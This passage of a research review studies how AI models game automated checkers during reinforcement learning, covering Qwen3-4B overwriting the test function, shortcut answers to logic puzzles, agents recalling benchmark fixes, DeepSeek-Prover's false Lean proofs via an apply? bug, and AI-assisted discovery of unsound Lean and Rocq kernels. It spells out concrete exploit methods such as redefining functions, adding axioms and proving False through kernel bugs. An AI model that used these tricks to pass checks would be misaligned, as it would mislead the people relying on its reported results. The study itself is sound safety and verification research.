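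To catch this, they use isomorphic perturbation testing, which checks each answer a second time on a copy of the task where only the names of the trains and cars have changed. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, while a list of names fails. Any answer that passes the first check but fails the second counts as a shortcut. The test needs only the model's output, so it works on models whose reasoning is private.

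GPT-5 models and Olmo 3, which were trained with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, produced shortcuts. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which Helff and colleagues class as trained without it, produced none. All the models together produced 40 shortcuts in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-mini produced none at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. In some answers, the list was inside what looked like a general rule.

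The comparison between model families is weak evidence about training because the families differ in many other ways. Helff and colleagues provide stronger evidence from a controlled run. They trained two copies of one base model with the same pipeline, rewarding one through the original verifier and the other through the renamed task. Shortcuts spread only in the first copy. The task statement gives the conditions an answer must meet, so neither copy needed to see the verifier or to have read about it, and reinforcement clearly caused the spread. The experiment used only one kind of logic puzzle.

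A coding environment built around Qwen3-4B shows the same thing for a widely documented trick. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* introduces the environment, in which the model can overwrite the tests that evaluate it. According to an informal write-up, the prompt includes the name of the function that will run the tests, but not the fact that a submission can redefine it. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. In every run with the loophole open, hacking overtook honest solutions within about 80 to 100 training steps. Afterwards, the model passed by hacking 79% of the time, and in another 14% of cases it solved the problem but also overwrote the tests. Copies trained with the loophole closed hardly ever hacked.

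The evaluation used other names for the test function, so the model had learned more than a fixed string. Its replacement functions also varied. Some were empty, some printed results without checking them, and some tested only the easy examples from the problem statement.

The starting rate is surprisingly low. Each step used 256 answers, so the exposure was at most about 0.23 per step, roughly an eighth of the lowest exposure that led to exploitation in the main runs by Lyu and colleagues. One reason may be that training compared answers in larger groups. By the earlier formula, a lone success among 16 answers gets a weight of about 3.75, compared with 2.5 among eight. Although the two experiments differ in many other settings, a team shouldn't treat the exposures measured in one as a general safety threshold.

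The source of the first 0.09% is unknown. Qwen3-4B's training text could have described overwritten tests. The model could also have defined a test function because programmers often do so when they finish a solution, and the evaluation happened to count it.

### Weak tests with no trick involved

A suite can also pass bad programs because it tests too little. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how this affects training, and fixed the main analyses before collecting the data. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 short Python problems in two sets of five runs, with 400 steps per run. One set used the original tests, about three per problem, and the other used about 105 automatically generated tests per problem.

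The runs with the weak tests received 8.37 percentage points more reward, but their models finished only 0.20 points behind on held-out problems. Zhang ruled out a gap above 0.75 points with 95% confidence. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger suite did not grow during training. Zhang checked all 2,821 of these programs and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. Many of the rest failed because of faults in the additional tests.

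The models made the same mistakes before training. Zhang sampled the untrained models on the problems with the most persistent errors and kept only the programs that the weak tests accepted. In nine of 11 cases, these programs produced the characteristic wrong output at least as often as programs sampled after training. Two other small models gave broadly similar results. A search for signs of deliberate tricks found none.

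So the weak suite accepted errors that the model already made, and training neither taught new ones nor spread the old ones. The opposite happened with Qwen3-4B, probably because overwriting the test function works on every problem and an honest mistake doesn't, as in *SimHack*. The models had at most about 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently. For the argument about recall, the study is mainly a warning that a large number of false accepts doesn't imply any knowledge of the checker. Zhang could also predict where false accepts would occur by drawing 16 samples per problem from the untrained model, and this prediction had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the false accepts rewarded in training.

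### Remembered answers and remembered flaws

Models remember a good deal about public benchmarks. The best-documented case is the audit in OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its prompts to draw out what they remembered. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a source code comment verbatim, and Gemini needed only a task's identifier. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have leaked them, a separate model checked the strongest examples for leaks.

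A fix that a model reproduces from memory or pastes from the web works, so passing it isn't a false accept. A model that remembered a flaw in the tests, however, would know how a wrong patch could pass.

One of OpenAI's examples lies between the two. The hidden tests for a task from the web framework Django required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled from release notes that Django had added this parameter at about that time. This memory revealed what the checker required, but the checker's flaw was that it rejected correct programs, so the memory helped the model pass an unfair test. To get an incorrect program accepted, a model would instead need to know what the checker fails to catch. OpenAI didn't ask the models what they knew about weaknesses in the harness, though the same method of questioning could be used for that.

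Agents also use remembered answers during their work. Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, ran three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual in containers with all later commits removed. Without network access, the agents still tried a shortcut in 59–91% of runs and gained something from one in 24–34%. Because the other sources were closed, memory is the most likely explanation for many of these gains. On DeepSWE, a newer benchmark of original tasks, two of the models gained nothing from shortcuts without the network, as one would expect if there was nothing to remember. The third, a DeepSeek model, gained something in 24% of runs, which doesn't fit that explanation.

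Ludwig and colleagues used the same three models as a panel of judges, though the panel agreed with human reviewers about attempts 87.8% of the time. Instructing the models to build an original solution cut attempts to between 9% and 14% on SWE-bench Multilingual. An instruction can't remove a memory, so this one made the models less likely to use what they remembered.

The most suggestive evidence that models remember checkers' flaws from training is a single run in Gui's experiment, where the repositories contained no later commits. A DeepSeek model working on a Linux bug reasoned that benchmarks often copy a repository at its starting commit and may leave the fix somewhere inside. It then searched for hidden commits. Nothing in its environment had this leak, so the model can't have read about it there or discovered it by trial, and must have learned of it in training.

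As with Gui's other traces, the run doesn't show whether recall or reinforcement was responsible. Gui cites public reports from 2025 that describe this leak in SWE-bench, and such text could easily have reached the training data along with the benchmark's answers. Claude Opus 4.8 had presumably read much of the same public text, but it didn't search for a leaked fix on any of the 20 tasks. It may behave differently in other settings, since Cursor's review found an Opus 4.8 model taking fixes from the web in most of its runs.

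### Why familiar tricks are weak evidence of recall

Most of the tricks that models use are already published, as one would expect if models recalled them. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) supports this reading. It reports that models allowed to cheat readily applied known methods but were much less likely to invent new ones. Models that worked out each exploit from the harness should show more variety.

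A model could also work out the common tricks without having read about cheating. The tricks are short and combine facts found in programming manuals: a Python program can set its own exit code, a later definition replaces an earlier one, and a class can define what equality means. People would notice and publish the easiest tricks first, so a model that reinvented them would produce much the same list as one that remembered them. Models exploited bugs built specifically for the text games, which shows that they don't depend on published exploits.

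Differences between models suggest that training after pretraining is a third influence. In *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), where agents carry out machine-learning research, 22 of the 24 hacks by GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 involved writing training data from the test questions. GPT models hacked rarely, and in three of four cases they reran the same recipe with different random seeds and kept the best result. *ImpossibleBench* found similar differences between developers' models in coding. If developers pretrain on largely the same public text, that text can't easily explain these differences. Later training is a better explanation because each developer does it differently, though it may only affect which tricks a model uses from a set available to all of them.

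A better test would use two flaws that are equally easy to exploit, one publicly described before the training cutoff and one never described. The harness would be hidden, and the prompt would not hint at either flaw. If models tried the documented flaw far more often, knowledge from training would be the natural explanation. Running the same test on a model before reinforcement learning would help show whether pretraining text alone was enough. None of the test-suite studies described here did this. The test would work best with long or peculiar exploits, because a model is unlikely to reinvent those by chance. Early exits and edited tests are too simple, since a model could think of them without having read about them.

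## Proof assistants: loopholes used by trained provers

Lean is much harder to fool than a test suite, because its kernel checks every step of a proof, whereas a test suite checks a program's output on only a few inputs. But the kernel is only one part of the software that turns a text file into a reported result, and the exploits in this section all target other parts. One exploit is unusual enough to give some evidence of where it came from.

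### From source text to an accepted theorem

A prover here is a language model trained to write proofs in a formal language such as Lean. It outputs plain text, which Lean's parser turns into a syntax tree. The elaborator then fills in what the text leaves implicit, such as the type of each variable. Most proofs consist of tactics, commands that run small programs to build parts of the argument. The tactics together produce a proof term, a formal object that records the whole proof. If the kernel confirms that the term proves the statement, Lean adds the theorem to its environment, the collection of results that later proofs can use.

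Lean accepts axioms without proof, and the command `#print axioms` lists the ones a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three, called `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`.

Users don't have to trust the elaborator or the tactics to reason correctly, because the kernel would reject a bad proof term. But these parts can still pass the kernel the wrong statement, or pass it nothing at all. Suppose someone asks for a proof that 2 + 2 = 5. Here are four ways to get a file that compiles:

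| What the file contains | Warning? | Axioms listed |
|---|---|---|
| `theorem toy : 2 + 2 = 5 := by sorry` | Yes | `sorryAx` |
| `axiom cheat : 2 + 2 = 5`, then a theorem that cites `cheat` | No | `cheat` |
| `theorem toy (h : 2 + 2 = 5) : 2 + 2 = 5 := h` | No | None |
| A proof by `native_decide`, using a function whose compiled code gives a wrong answer | No | `Lean.ofReduceBool` |

In the first file, `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. The second file assumes what it should prove. The third has a complete and correct proof of a different theorem: if 2 + 2 = 5, then 2 + 2 = 5. The list of axioms doesn't show this substitution, so someone has to compare the theorem with the one requested.

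In the fourth file, the `native_decide` tactic runs compiled code and accepts the answer as proved, which means trusting Lean's whole compiler as well as its kernel. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes this as a real risk. It reports that proofs of `False`, Lean's name for a statement that can never hold, have resulted from compiler bugs and from a feature that lets programmers replace a function's compiled code.

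A file can also keep a theorem's wording but change what the words mean. In May 2025 a user of Lean's discussion forum posted a few lines that redefine `Real.sqrt` to return its input unchanged. Lean then accepts a one-word proof that the square root of 2 is 2. SafeVerify, a tool that compares the compiled theorem with the one requested, rejected the file.

These tricks work even when the kernel correctly checks whatever it receives. The Collatz "disproof", by contrast, relied on a kernel bug that caused the kernel to accept an invalid proof term.

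### A proof that the kernel never received

The best-documented exploit by a trained prover involves DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released at the end of April 2025. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) describe versions with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. They reported that the larger one solved 88.9% of the test problems in miniF2F, a set of mostly competition-level problems, and 49 of 658 in PutnamBench, which draws on a hard undergraduate competition.

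Forum users soon noticed that two PutnamBench proofs printed in the report relied on `apply?`, a tactic that searches Lean's library for a result that might finish the current step. It is meant for people still working on a proof. If no result finishes the step, `apply?` prints suggestions and fills the gap with `sorry`, so a finished proof has little reason to contain it.

Lean normally warns about such a gap. Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, worked out why it hadn't done so in Lean 4.9.0, the version DeepSeek used:

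1. `apply?` fills the gap with a "synthetic" `sorry`, a kind that Lean reserves for places where it has already reported an error. But `apply?` hasn't reported one.
2. Elsewhere, the proof uses an expression whose universe level is undetermined. (Lean sorts types into levels, called universes, to avoid paradoxes.) This is an error, and the elaborator raises it.
3. The error message contains the synthetic `sorry`, so Lean hides it, as if it merely followed from an error the user had already seen.
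4. The hidden error still stops Lean before it adds the theorem to the environment, which is the step that would have produced the warning about `sorry`.

The user sees no error or warning, even though there is no theorem. Zhu reduced the exploit to a three-line "proof" of `False`, which passed a build that treats warnings as failures. It also passed lean4checker, a tool that runs compiled theorems through the kernel again, presumably because there was no theorem to recheck.

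Kim Morrison, a Lean developer, called the fault a user-interface bug rather than a soundness bug, because nobody could use the supposed theorem to prove anything else. Morrison said that anyone running an automated pipeline should confirm that the theorem is in the environment. Lean 4.13.0 had already removed this form of the fault, but Zhu found a variant in the then-latest release. The developers fixed that variant in 4.20.0.

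In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, Rute (2025) counted at least three affected proofs, one for miniF2F and two for PutnamBench. Other users checked all 439 miniF2F solutions that DeepSeek had released and found that the one with `apply?` was the only bad proof. The share of test problems solved in that set matches the larger model's score, so the bad proof probably came from that model. The two PutnamBench proofs came from the smaller one. The miniF2F proof triggered the fault with `Type*`, which stands for a type at an unspecified level, while the PutnamBench proofs used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function on infinite sizes that is irrelevant to those problems.

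Rute noted that `#print axioms` would have caught all three false proofs that the Lean 4.9.0 build missed, though only by reporting that the theorem didn't exist. In the newer Lean 4.19.0, however, `#print axioms` wrongly reported that a theorem with a `sorry` and an undetermined universe level depended on no axioms, even though compiling the theorem produced an error.

### How many accepted proofs were false

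*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) gives a better measure of how much the exploit matters than three bad proofs can. Vamshi and Yang tested Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, Kimina-Prover-Preview-Distill-7B and the smaller DeepSeek model in two ways. In one, the model wrote complete proofs independently. In the other, a tree search proposed intermediate steps and used Lean's checks to decide which to develop further. They then ran `#print axioms` on every proof that compiled and removed those that depended on `sorryAx`.

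These are the results for the DeepSeek model on 659 PutnamBench problems:

| Method | Attempts per problem | Solved before audit | Solved after audit | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent proofs | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Independent proofs | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

With independent proofs, quadrupling the number of attempts added one real solution and four false ones. Tree search produced more false proofs, but also more real ones, and at 128 attempts the share of false proofs was almost the same for both methods. Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the false proofs to the search procedure. The counts are small and come from single runs, so the differences between rows may be due to chance.

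Even with a modest limit of 32 attempts per problem, false proofs were not rare among the accepted ones. That limit comes to 21,088 proofs across the benchmark. The exploit may have succeeded in only a handful of them, but this was enough to invalidate nearly a third of the results because the model solved just nine problems without it. On the easier miniF2F test set, none of the same model's accepted proofs depended on `sorryAx`. As with the verifiers discussed earlier, accepted answers are least reliable where correct answers are rare.

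Difficulty isn't the only factor in whether the model uses the exploit. The model solved about a third of a set of 200 physics problems, but it wrote proofs resembling the exploit for only one problem, and none of those proofs compiled. Vamshi and Yang suggest that the model didn't know enough about formal physics to write a proof in which the exploit would work.

Vamshi and Yang used Lean 4.15.0, in which the original fault no longer hides the `sorry`. Morrison had shown that this version adds the theorem to the environment and issues the usual warning. In 2025, the Kimina team's proof-checking server, which Vamshi and Yang also used, had marked one of DeepSeek's printed proofs as using `sorry`. Yet Vamshi and Yang report that such proofs passed both compilation and "the standard sorry-token scan". Most likely, this scan searched the text of the proof for the word "sorry", which `apply?`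 doesn't put there. If so, an exploit of one flaw in Lean also worked in a later evaluation because of a different flaw.

### Cheating on the statement and its surroundings

Meituan, another Chinese company, found a wider range of tricks while training a prover with 560 billion parameters. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes proofs that compile but don't prove the requested theorem. Most of the tricks correspond to rows of the toy example. Some proofs alter the theorem, for instance by changing its conditions. Others introduce axioms that the model made up or left unproved. Still others rely on a "special compilation context", which presumably means surrounding commands that change how Lean interprets the theorem.

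Compiling the proofs couldn't expose these tricks, because the altered files are valid Lean. Meituan's team therefore wrote a separate parser that converts the original statement and the submitted proof into syntax trees, and rejected any proof whose tree didn't match the statement's. They used this check when collecting training proofs, and also checked for cheating during reinforcement learning. Comparing the trees can reveal a changed theorem, which a list of axioms can't. But the comparison works on the source text, so it can detect a change in meaning only if its designers anticipated the command that caused it.

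A prover can also benefit from a bad statement without changing anything. Someone has to translate each problem from ordinary language into Lean, and the kernel can't check whether the translation is faithful. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automated checks on 13 released versions of five Lean benchmarks. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, of which 398 came with a formal certificate that the statement was unprovable, contradictory or otherwise unsound. Half of those 398 were uses of axioms or `sorry` in one benchmark, DeepSeek's ProverBench. Several of the versions are copies of one another, so these totals aren't error rates.

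Many of the warnings concern conventions that differ from ordinary mathematics. In Lean, dividing by zero gives zero, and so does subtracting 3 from 2 if both are natural numbers. Another kind of mistake makes a problem trivial. One problem concerned an infinite word whose shortest repeating period is $N$, and its translation included the condition that the word has no period smaller than $N$. Every word has period zero, so the conditions contradicted each other and any conclusion could be proved from them.

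Flawed problem statements can lower or raise provers' scores. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 problems that were impossible as stated, after which DeepSeek's 7B model solved three and a Kimina model solved two. On another benchmark, correcting statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores. *ProofGate*, an audit tool for Lean provers, checks separately whether a proof is complete, whether the statement matches the problem, and whether the statement is vacuous.

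A prover can prove a statement that is weaker than intended without knowing the checker's flaws. For example, Harmonic's system Aristotle found a trivial proof of the formal version of a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. That version was weaker than Erdős had intended, which nobody had noticed before the proof. Like the wrong programs that passed Zhang's weak test suite, this is a false accept that doesn't show whether the prover recalled a flaw from its training text. However, people do publish lists of errors in benchmarks, and a later model could learn from such a list which statements contain a contradiction.

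### Recall or reinforcement

DeepSeek's model can't have been trained on a write-up of the `apply?` fault if Zhu's was the first, because Zhu posted it on 2 May 2025, after the model's release. Zhu knew of no earlier report, but Rute wrote that nobody in the discussion knew whether anyone had been aware of the bug before. Lean's developers had changed the relevant code for version 4.13.0, so someone could have described a related problem. Forum members had also discussed the fact that `apply?` closes goals it hasn't proved. That discussion could have been in the training data, but it would have covered only one of the two conditions for the fault, because in 4.9.0 a failed `apply?` produces a warning unless the proof also contains an undetermined universe level.

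Training on Lean's verdicts explains the exploit even if the model had read nothing about it. DeepSeek repeatedly sampled proofs from its provers and added the ones Lean accepted to the fine-tuning data. It also used reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a proof that passed and 0 for one that didn't. Each round covered 256 problems with 32 attempts at each, or 8,192 proofs, so even a combination that the model wrote once in several thousand attempts would soon have appeared. Ren and colleagues compared the 32 attempts at each problem with one another. If they scaled the rewards as Lyu and colleagues did, a lone accepted proof would have had a weight of about 5.5, compared with 2.5 in a group of eight.

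The 7B version of V2 started from the same pretrained model as DeepSeek's earlier prover, V1.5. In *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), a forum thread, Huajian Xin of the V1.5 team said that he hadn't seen `apply?` in any of V1.5's proofs. V1.5 also relied on Lean's warnings to reject bad proofs. If Xin's recollection is right, the models' shared pretraining wasn't enough to produce the exploit, and something in V2's later training was needed. One forum member suggested that V2's method of splitting proofs into small subgoals left the model stuck on steps that only `apply?` could close.

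The other provers tested by Vamshi and Yang fit the same explanation. Goedel and Kimina were also trained with feedback from proof assistants, but the audit found no accepted proof from either that depended on `sorryAx`. Kimina's server could already detect at least one of DeepSeek's bad proofs. If the Kimina team trained with that server, their model would have received no reward for the exploit. These findings also cast doubt on the claim by Ammanamanchi and colleagues that provers trained with reinforcement learning "will find and exploit any verification loophole that increases reward". The DeepSeek model used the exploit on few problems, although Rute pointed out in Jiang's thread that it could have solved every problem that way.

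The later tests also make run-time reading unlikely. The model received none of Lean's messages while writing its proofs, and it still produced the exploit in a version of Lean where the original fault no longer worked. According to the table near the start of the report, an old exploit that persists after the checker changes suggests recall or reinforcement. Recall of a write-up is improbable, so reinforcement is the best explanation.

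The evidence on *LongCat-Flash-Prover* is much less informative. By May 2025, almost a year before its publication, forum members had publicly described how a model could redefine symbols, add axioms, switch off protective options or interfere with the program running the checks, so LongCat could have learned about such tricks from public text. It was also trained on Lean's verdicts, and it could call Lean while working on a proof and learn from the responses. It could therefore have learned to cheat by any of these three routes, and probably by reasoning as well. The descriptions of its cheating don't favour any of the four over the others.

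Participants in Jiang's thread also discussed the assumption behind the argument for limited search. One suggested that a prover might run operating-system commands to fake a successful check. Zhu thought this very unlikely because such code doesn't appear in the training data. Alex Meiburg replied that any large model has certainly seen Lean code that communicates with the operating system, and could put the pieces together during training. Zhu accepted the criticism. The exchange is now in a public archive, along with working examples of several other tricks.

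Only a model that had never received feedback from Lean could provide evidence that a prover learned a loophole in pretraining. One test would be to sample DeepSeek's V1.5 base model on hard theorems and count how often it combines `apply?` with an undetermined universe level. If it did so far more often than its use of each alone would predict, it must have learned the combination before any reinforcement learning.

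A second test could compare general-purpose models whose training text ends before May 2025, when the reports were published, with models whose text ends later, excluding any trained on Lean proofs with a checker. Each model would try to prove a false theorem in Lean 4.9.0 without access to the web or to Lean's responses. A model is unlikely to write an unexplained step through `Cardinal.toNat` followed by `apply?` by accident, so if only the later models wrote it, they probably recalled it from the reports.

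## Proof assistants: AI searches for unsound kernels

DeepSeek's false proofs never reached Lean's kernel. A soundness bug in the kernel does more damage, because Lean then accepts false theorems and later proofs can rely on them. People had found such bugs by hand for years, and in 2026 they began finding them with language models. Between July and September, they reported four in Lean's kernel and one in the runtime, the software the kernel runs on.

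### Why one proof of False is enough

Lean and Rocq both define `False` as a statement that has no proof. A proof by cases must cover every way an assumption could hold. `False` has no way to hold, so a proof by cases that starts from it has no cases to cover and is complete immediately, whatever the goal. For a more familiar example from arithmetic, suppose someone has proved that 1 = 0. Multiplying both sides by any number $n$ gives $n = 0$, so every number equals zero, and 2 + 2 = 5 follows because both sides are zero.

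For this reason, people who look for soundness bugs try to prove `False` rather than a particular theorem. With one more line, they can turn a proof of `False` into a "proof" of the Collatz conjecture or of its negation. The exploit works on every problem, as does the overwritten test function that Qwen3-4B learned to use. A prover trained on an unsound kernel's verdicts could therefore use this exploit to earn a reward on every theorem.

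The Machine Logic blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?*, prompted by the Collatz "disproof", notes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. In Coq, they had been finding about one critical bug a year.

### Agents with lists of past bugs

In March 2026, Stérin set agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to search several proof checkers for a proof of `False`. The agents had lists of past soundness bugs and tips from experts. Over about 72 hours of compute, they produced seven proofs of `False` in Rocq, none in Lean's official kernel, two in nanoda and one in lean4lean. Nanoda and lean4lean are alternative checkers for Lean proofs.

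Coq's earlier rate was about one critical bug a year, so seven would be about seven years' worth. The comparison is rough because several of the proofs could depend on the same flaw.

This experiment comes closest to testing what published flaws add to a search. But every agent had the lists, so we can't tell how many of the proofs the agents would have found without them. Comparing Rocq with Lean doesn't help much. Rocq's higher count could be due to its more precise tips, since a precise tip can narrow the code an agent has to study from a whole kernel to one function. But Rocq may also have had more flaws to find.

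Taking the lists out of the prompt wouldn't give a clean comparison either. Opus 4.6's training data presumably included some version of Coq's list of critical bugs, so agents without the lists would still have whatever the model retained from it. A better design would give half of the agents a list of flaws published after the model's training cutoff and the other half no list, then ask both groups to find related flaws that nobody had reported.

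In one recent Rocq bug, a small oversight made `False` provable. Rocq accepts a recursive function only if it is certain to stop, and its guard checker enforces this by requiring each recursive call to work on a smaller piece of the input. VulnCheck, a company that catalogues security flaws, describes how this check failed for functions that call one another. An argument could grow when one function passed it to the next but keep its earlier "smaller" label. Rocq therefore accepted a function that never stops, which yielded a number equal to its own successor. Subtracting that number from both sides gives 0 = 1.

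`Print Assumptions`, Rocq's counterpart to Lean's `#print axioms`, reported that the proof depended on no unproved assumptions. The bug entered with Coq 8.20 and lasted until Rocq 9.2.0. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-72703* (2026), a public catalogue of security flaws published the bug on 24 August. It isn't clear whether Stérin's agents had found the bug.

### The Lean bugs of summer 2026

Most of the Lean exploits need a metaprogram, Lean code that runs while Lean processes a file. A metaprogram can build a definition and pass it directly to the kernel, skipping the elaborator's usual checks. It can also interfere with the process it runs in. For proofs that may be fraudulent, Lean's developers recommend a tool called comparator, which exports the finished proof as plain data and checks it separately. In the notes for version 4.33.0, the developers therefore distinguish bugs that work only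 inside the same process from bugs that still work after the export.

| Release with the fix | Found by | Model | What an exploit needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1 (22 July) | Patrick Hulin | GPT-5.6 Sol | A metaprogram in the same process as the kernel |
| 4.32.2 (28 July) | Ramana Kumar | Not named | A metaprogram that sends a malformed definition to the kernel |
| 4.34.0 (14 September), three flaws | Daniel Selsam of OpenAI | OpenAI's internal models | Deliberately constructed input, and for one flaw at least 18 GB of free memory |

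Hulin's bug concerned free variables, which stand for something assumed temporarily, like the $n$ in "let $n$ be any number". A finished definition shouldn't contain a free variable, because the variable has no meaning outside the argument that introduced it. The kernel failed to reject free variables in the values of opaque definitions, whose contents Lean hides from later proofs. According to Lean's notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), the danger was limited because a metaprogram running in the kernel's process already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. Comparator was unaffected.

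Kumar's bug, the one behind the Collatz "disproof", was more serious because it survived the export. It was in how the kernel treats inductive types, which programmers define by listing the ways to build their members. For instance, a tree might be defined as a node that holds a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested because "tree" appears inside "list", and the kernel handles it by generating an auxiliary type that combines the two. Some container types have a phantom parameter, which none of their constructors mention. The auxiliary type omitted whatever the user supplied for that parameter, so the kernel never checked it.

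The exploit put a malformed expression in the unchecked place. Lean's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, an entry in a public collection of tests for Lean checkers, explains that the expression read a field of one structure from a value of an unrelated structure. This made it possible to prove `False` without using any axioms. Lean's elaborator would have rejected the expression, so the exploit had to bypass it. The developers, as quoted by skybrian, said the fault was in the implementation, not in Lean's underlying theory. Kumar published the "disproof" on 25 July, and Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of `False` three days later. The developers had a fix within an hour of Gopinathan's report.

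Lean's notes for version 4.34.0 (2026) describe Selsam's three flaws, the subtlest of which involves caching. A kernel constantly has to decide whether two expressions are equal. Lean's test never declares unequal expressions equal, but it misses some equalities, so it may find that A equals B and B equals C, yet miss that A equals C. To save time, the kernel cached its results by grouping expressions it had found equal. The first two comparisons put A and C in the same group, so whether the third succeeded could depend on whether those two had been made first.

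Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes an exploit in which the kernel got different results from the same comparison at two stages of generating a recursor. The kernel generates a recursor for every inductive type, as a rule for defining functions and proving statements by working through the type's constructors. The recursor has a type, which fixes the arguments it expects, and a computation rule, which specifies how to use them. The comparison succeeded while the kernel was building the type and failed while it was building the rule. Missing an equality is safe on its own, as is finding a true one, but the inconsistency left one part of the recursor expecting four arguments when the rule supplied three. The exploit used this mismatch to turn a proposition into the type of truth values, whose two members, true and false, are different. Because Lean treats any two proofs of a proposition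 as equal, it then had to treat true and false as equal.

The next flaw involved the same principle more directly. Because all proofs of a proposition count as equal, the kernel must not let anyone read data out of a proof, or two "equal" proofs could yield different data. To enforce this ban, the kernel must first determine whether a type is a proposition. When it couldn't finish that calculation, it returned "no" instead of rejecting the input, so the ban didn't apply.

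Selsam's remaining flaw was in the runtime's memory management. The runtime counts the references to each object to determine when its memory can be reused. The counter had 32 bits, so it wrapped around at about 4.3 billion. An exploit could force it to wrap, causing the runtime to release memory the kernel was still using, and could then extend this into a proof of `False`. The exploit did not require any error in the logic of the kernel's checks.

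In the published tests, version 4.28.0 of Lean's official kernel accepts both the Collatz exploit and the broken recursor. Lean releases come out roughly monthly, which would date that version to early 2026, around the time of Stérin's Lean experiment. So Opus 4.6 probably missed at least two ways to prove `False` in the kernel it searched. Later models, other search methods or more compute could explain why the summer searches did better.

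### A false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September the security company Trail of Bits published a very short Lean "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the fault was in a function that extracts part of a string, not in the kernel. When the requested part began at an extremely large position, the function's logical definition correctly gave an empty string, but the compiled version returned the whole string.

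The proof evaluated the same expression both ways. Lean's ordinary evaluation proved that the piece was empty, while `native_decide`, the tactic that relies on compiled code, proved that it contained some words. This made an empty string equal to a non-empty one, and Fermat's theorem followed from the contradiction. `#print axioms` listed an extra axiom for the compiled step, so a user who ran that command would have had a warning.

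Trail of Bits found the fault while testing a new method of code review with GPT-5.6. It affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. The developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report, but removing the mismatch between the two versions of the function took five days. Someone reviewing the function as ordinary code might have filed the mismatch as a minor string-handling bug, because it doesn't look like a logical error.

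### Finding a flaw, recalling one, and the ground between

Nobody has pointed to an earlier public description of the Lean kernel bugs that the models could have recalled. The bugs are therefore the clearest evidence that current models, working with people, can find new flaws in a small, heavily inspected checker.

The origin of half of the Collatz exploit is harder to determine. Kumar's file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which had a separate flaw in how it checked the reading of fields from structures. Lean's kernel skipped the malformed expression, and the old nanoda accepted it. Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda flaw, and its maintainer had fixed it, about a week before Gopinathan's report on Lean. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. If it had, it almost certainly read the report while working, because a report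 only days old would have been too recent for pretraining. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that several people found such bugs at once because models strong enough to find them had just become available.

Some flaws in Rocq are already documented, so a generator wouldn't need to discover them. VulnCheck describes one in which a module proves `False` by breaking the rules for universes, then passes the result on through a parameter that Rocq copies into the code that uses it. `Print Assumptions` doesn't detect the violation and reports that nothing is missing. Coq's bug list marks this flaw as unfixed and rates the risk as moderate for anyone who doesn't also run the separate checker. A generator that recalled the entry could identify which feature to misuse and which audit would fail to detect it.

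Fixed flaws can also remain exploitable, because teams often keep provers on old versions of Lean, as DeepSeek did with 4.9.0. The public test for the Collatz bug includes an explanation, a link to the original source and a file of about 1,100 lines that triggers the bug. It is meant to help developers make sure their checkers reject the exploit, but a future model may train on it. A model probably wouldn't memorise the whole file, but it could more easily remember that old kernels skip phantom parameters and rebuild the exploit from that.

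Lists of old flaws can also help in finding new ones, because flaws cluster. After the July bug, Lean's developers re-examined the arguments that drop out of the auxiliary type and found that a definition could hide another irregularity there, which the kernel checked too loosely. They closed that gap in 4.34.0 as a precaution. When they fixed the test for propositions, they found a copy of the old test in another file and fixed it too. In either case, someone who had read only the first report would have known where to look for the second problem.

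Past exploits also show how to turn odd kernel behavior into a proof of `False`, which may be the harder part of the work. An OpenAI agent built two exploits from the caching flaw. The first broke a recursor. According to Lean's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"*, the second read a truth value out of a proposition, which the flawed test for propositions also allowed. So a model that knows this step can look for any bug that allows it.

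Reports about neighbouring software can widen a search in the same way. In April 2026, kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* described testing a verified compression program with large numbers of machine-generated inputs. The test exposed a buffer overflow, a write past the end of a block of memory, in Lean's runtime. Anyone who had read that report would have had a reason to check the software beneath the kernel, though nothing connects it with Selsam's counter overflow five months later. None of these examples shows a model using a list of past flaws, and among the searches described here only Stérin's is known to have supplied one.

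### What deliberate searches leave unmeasured

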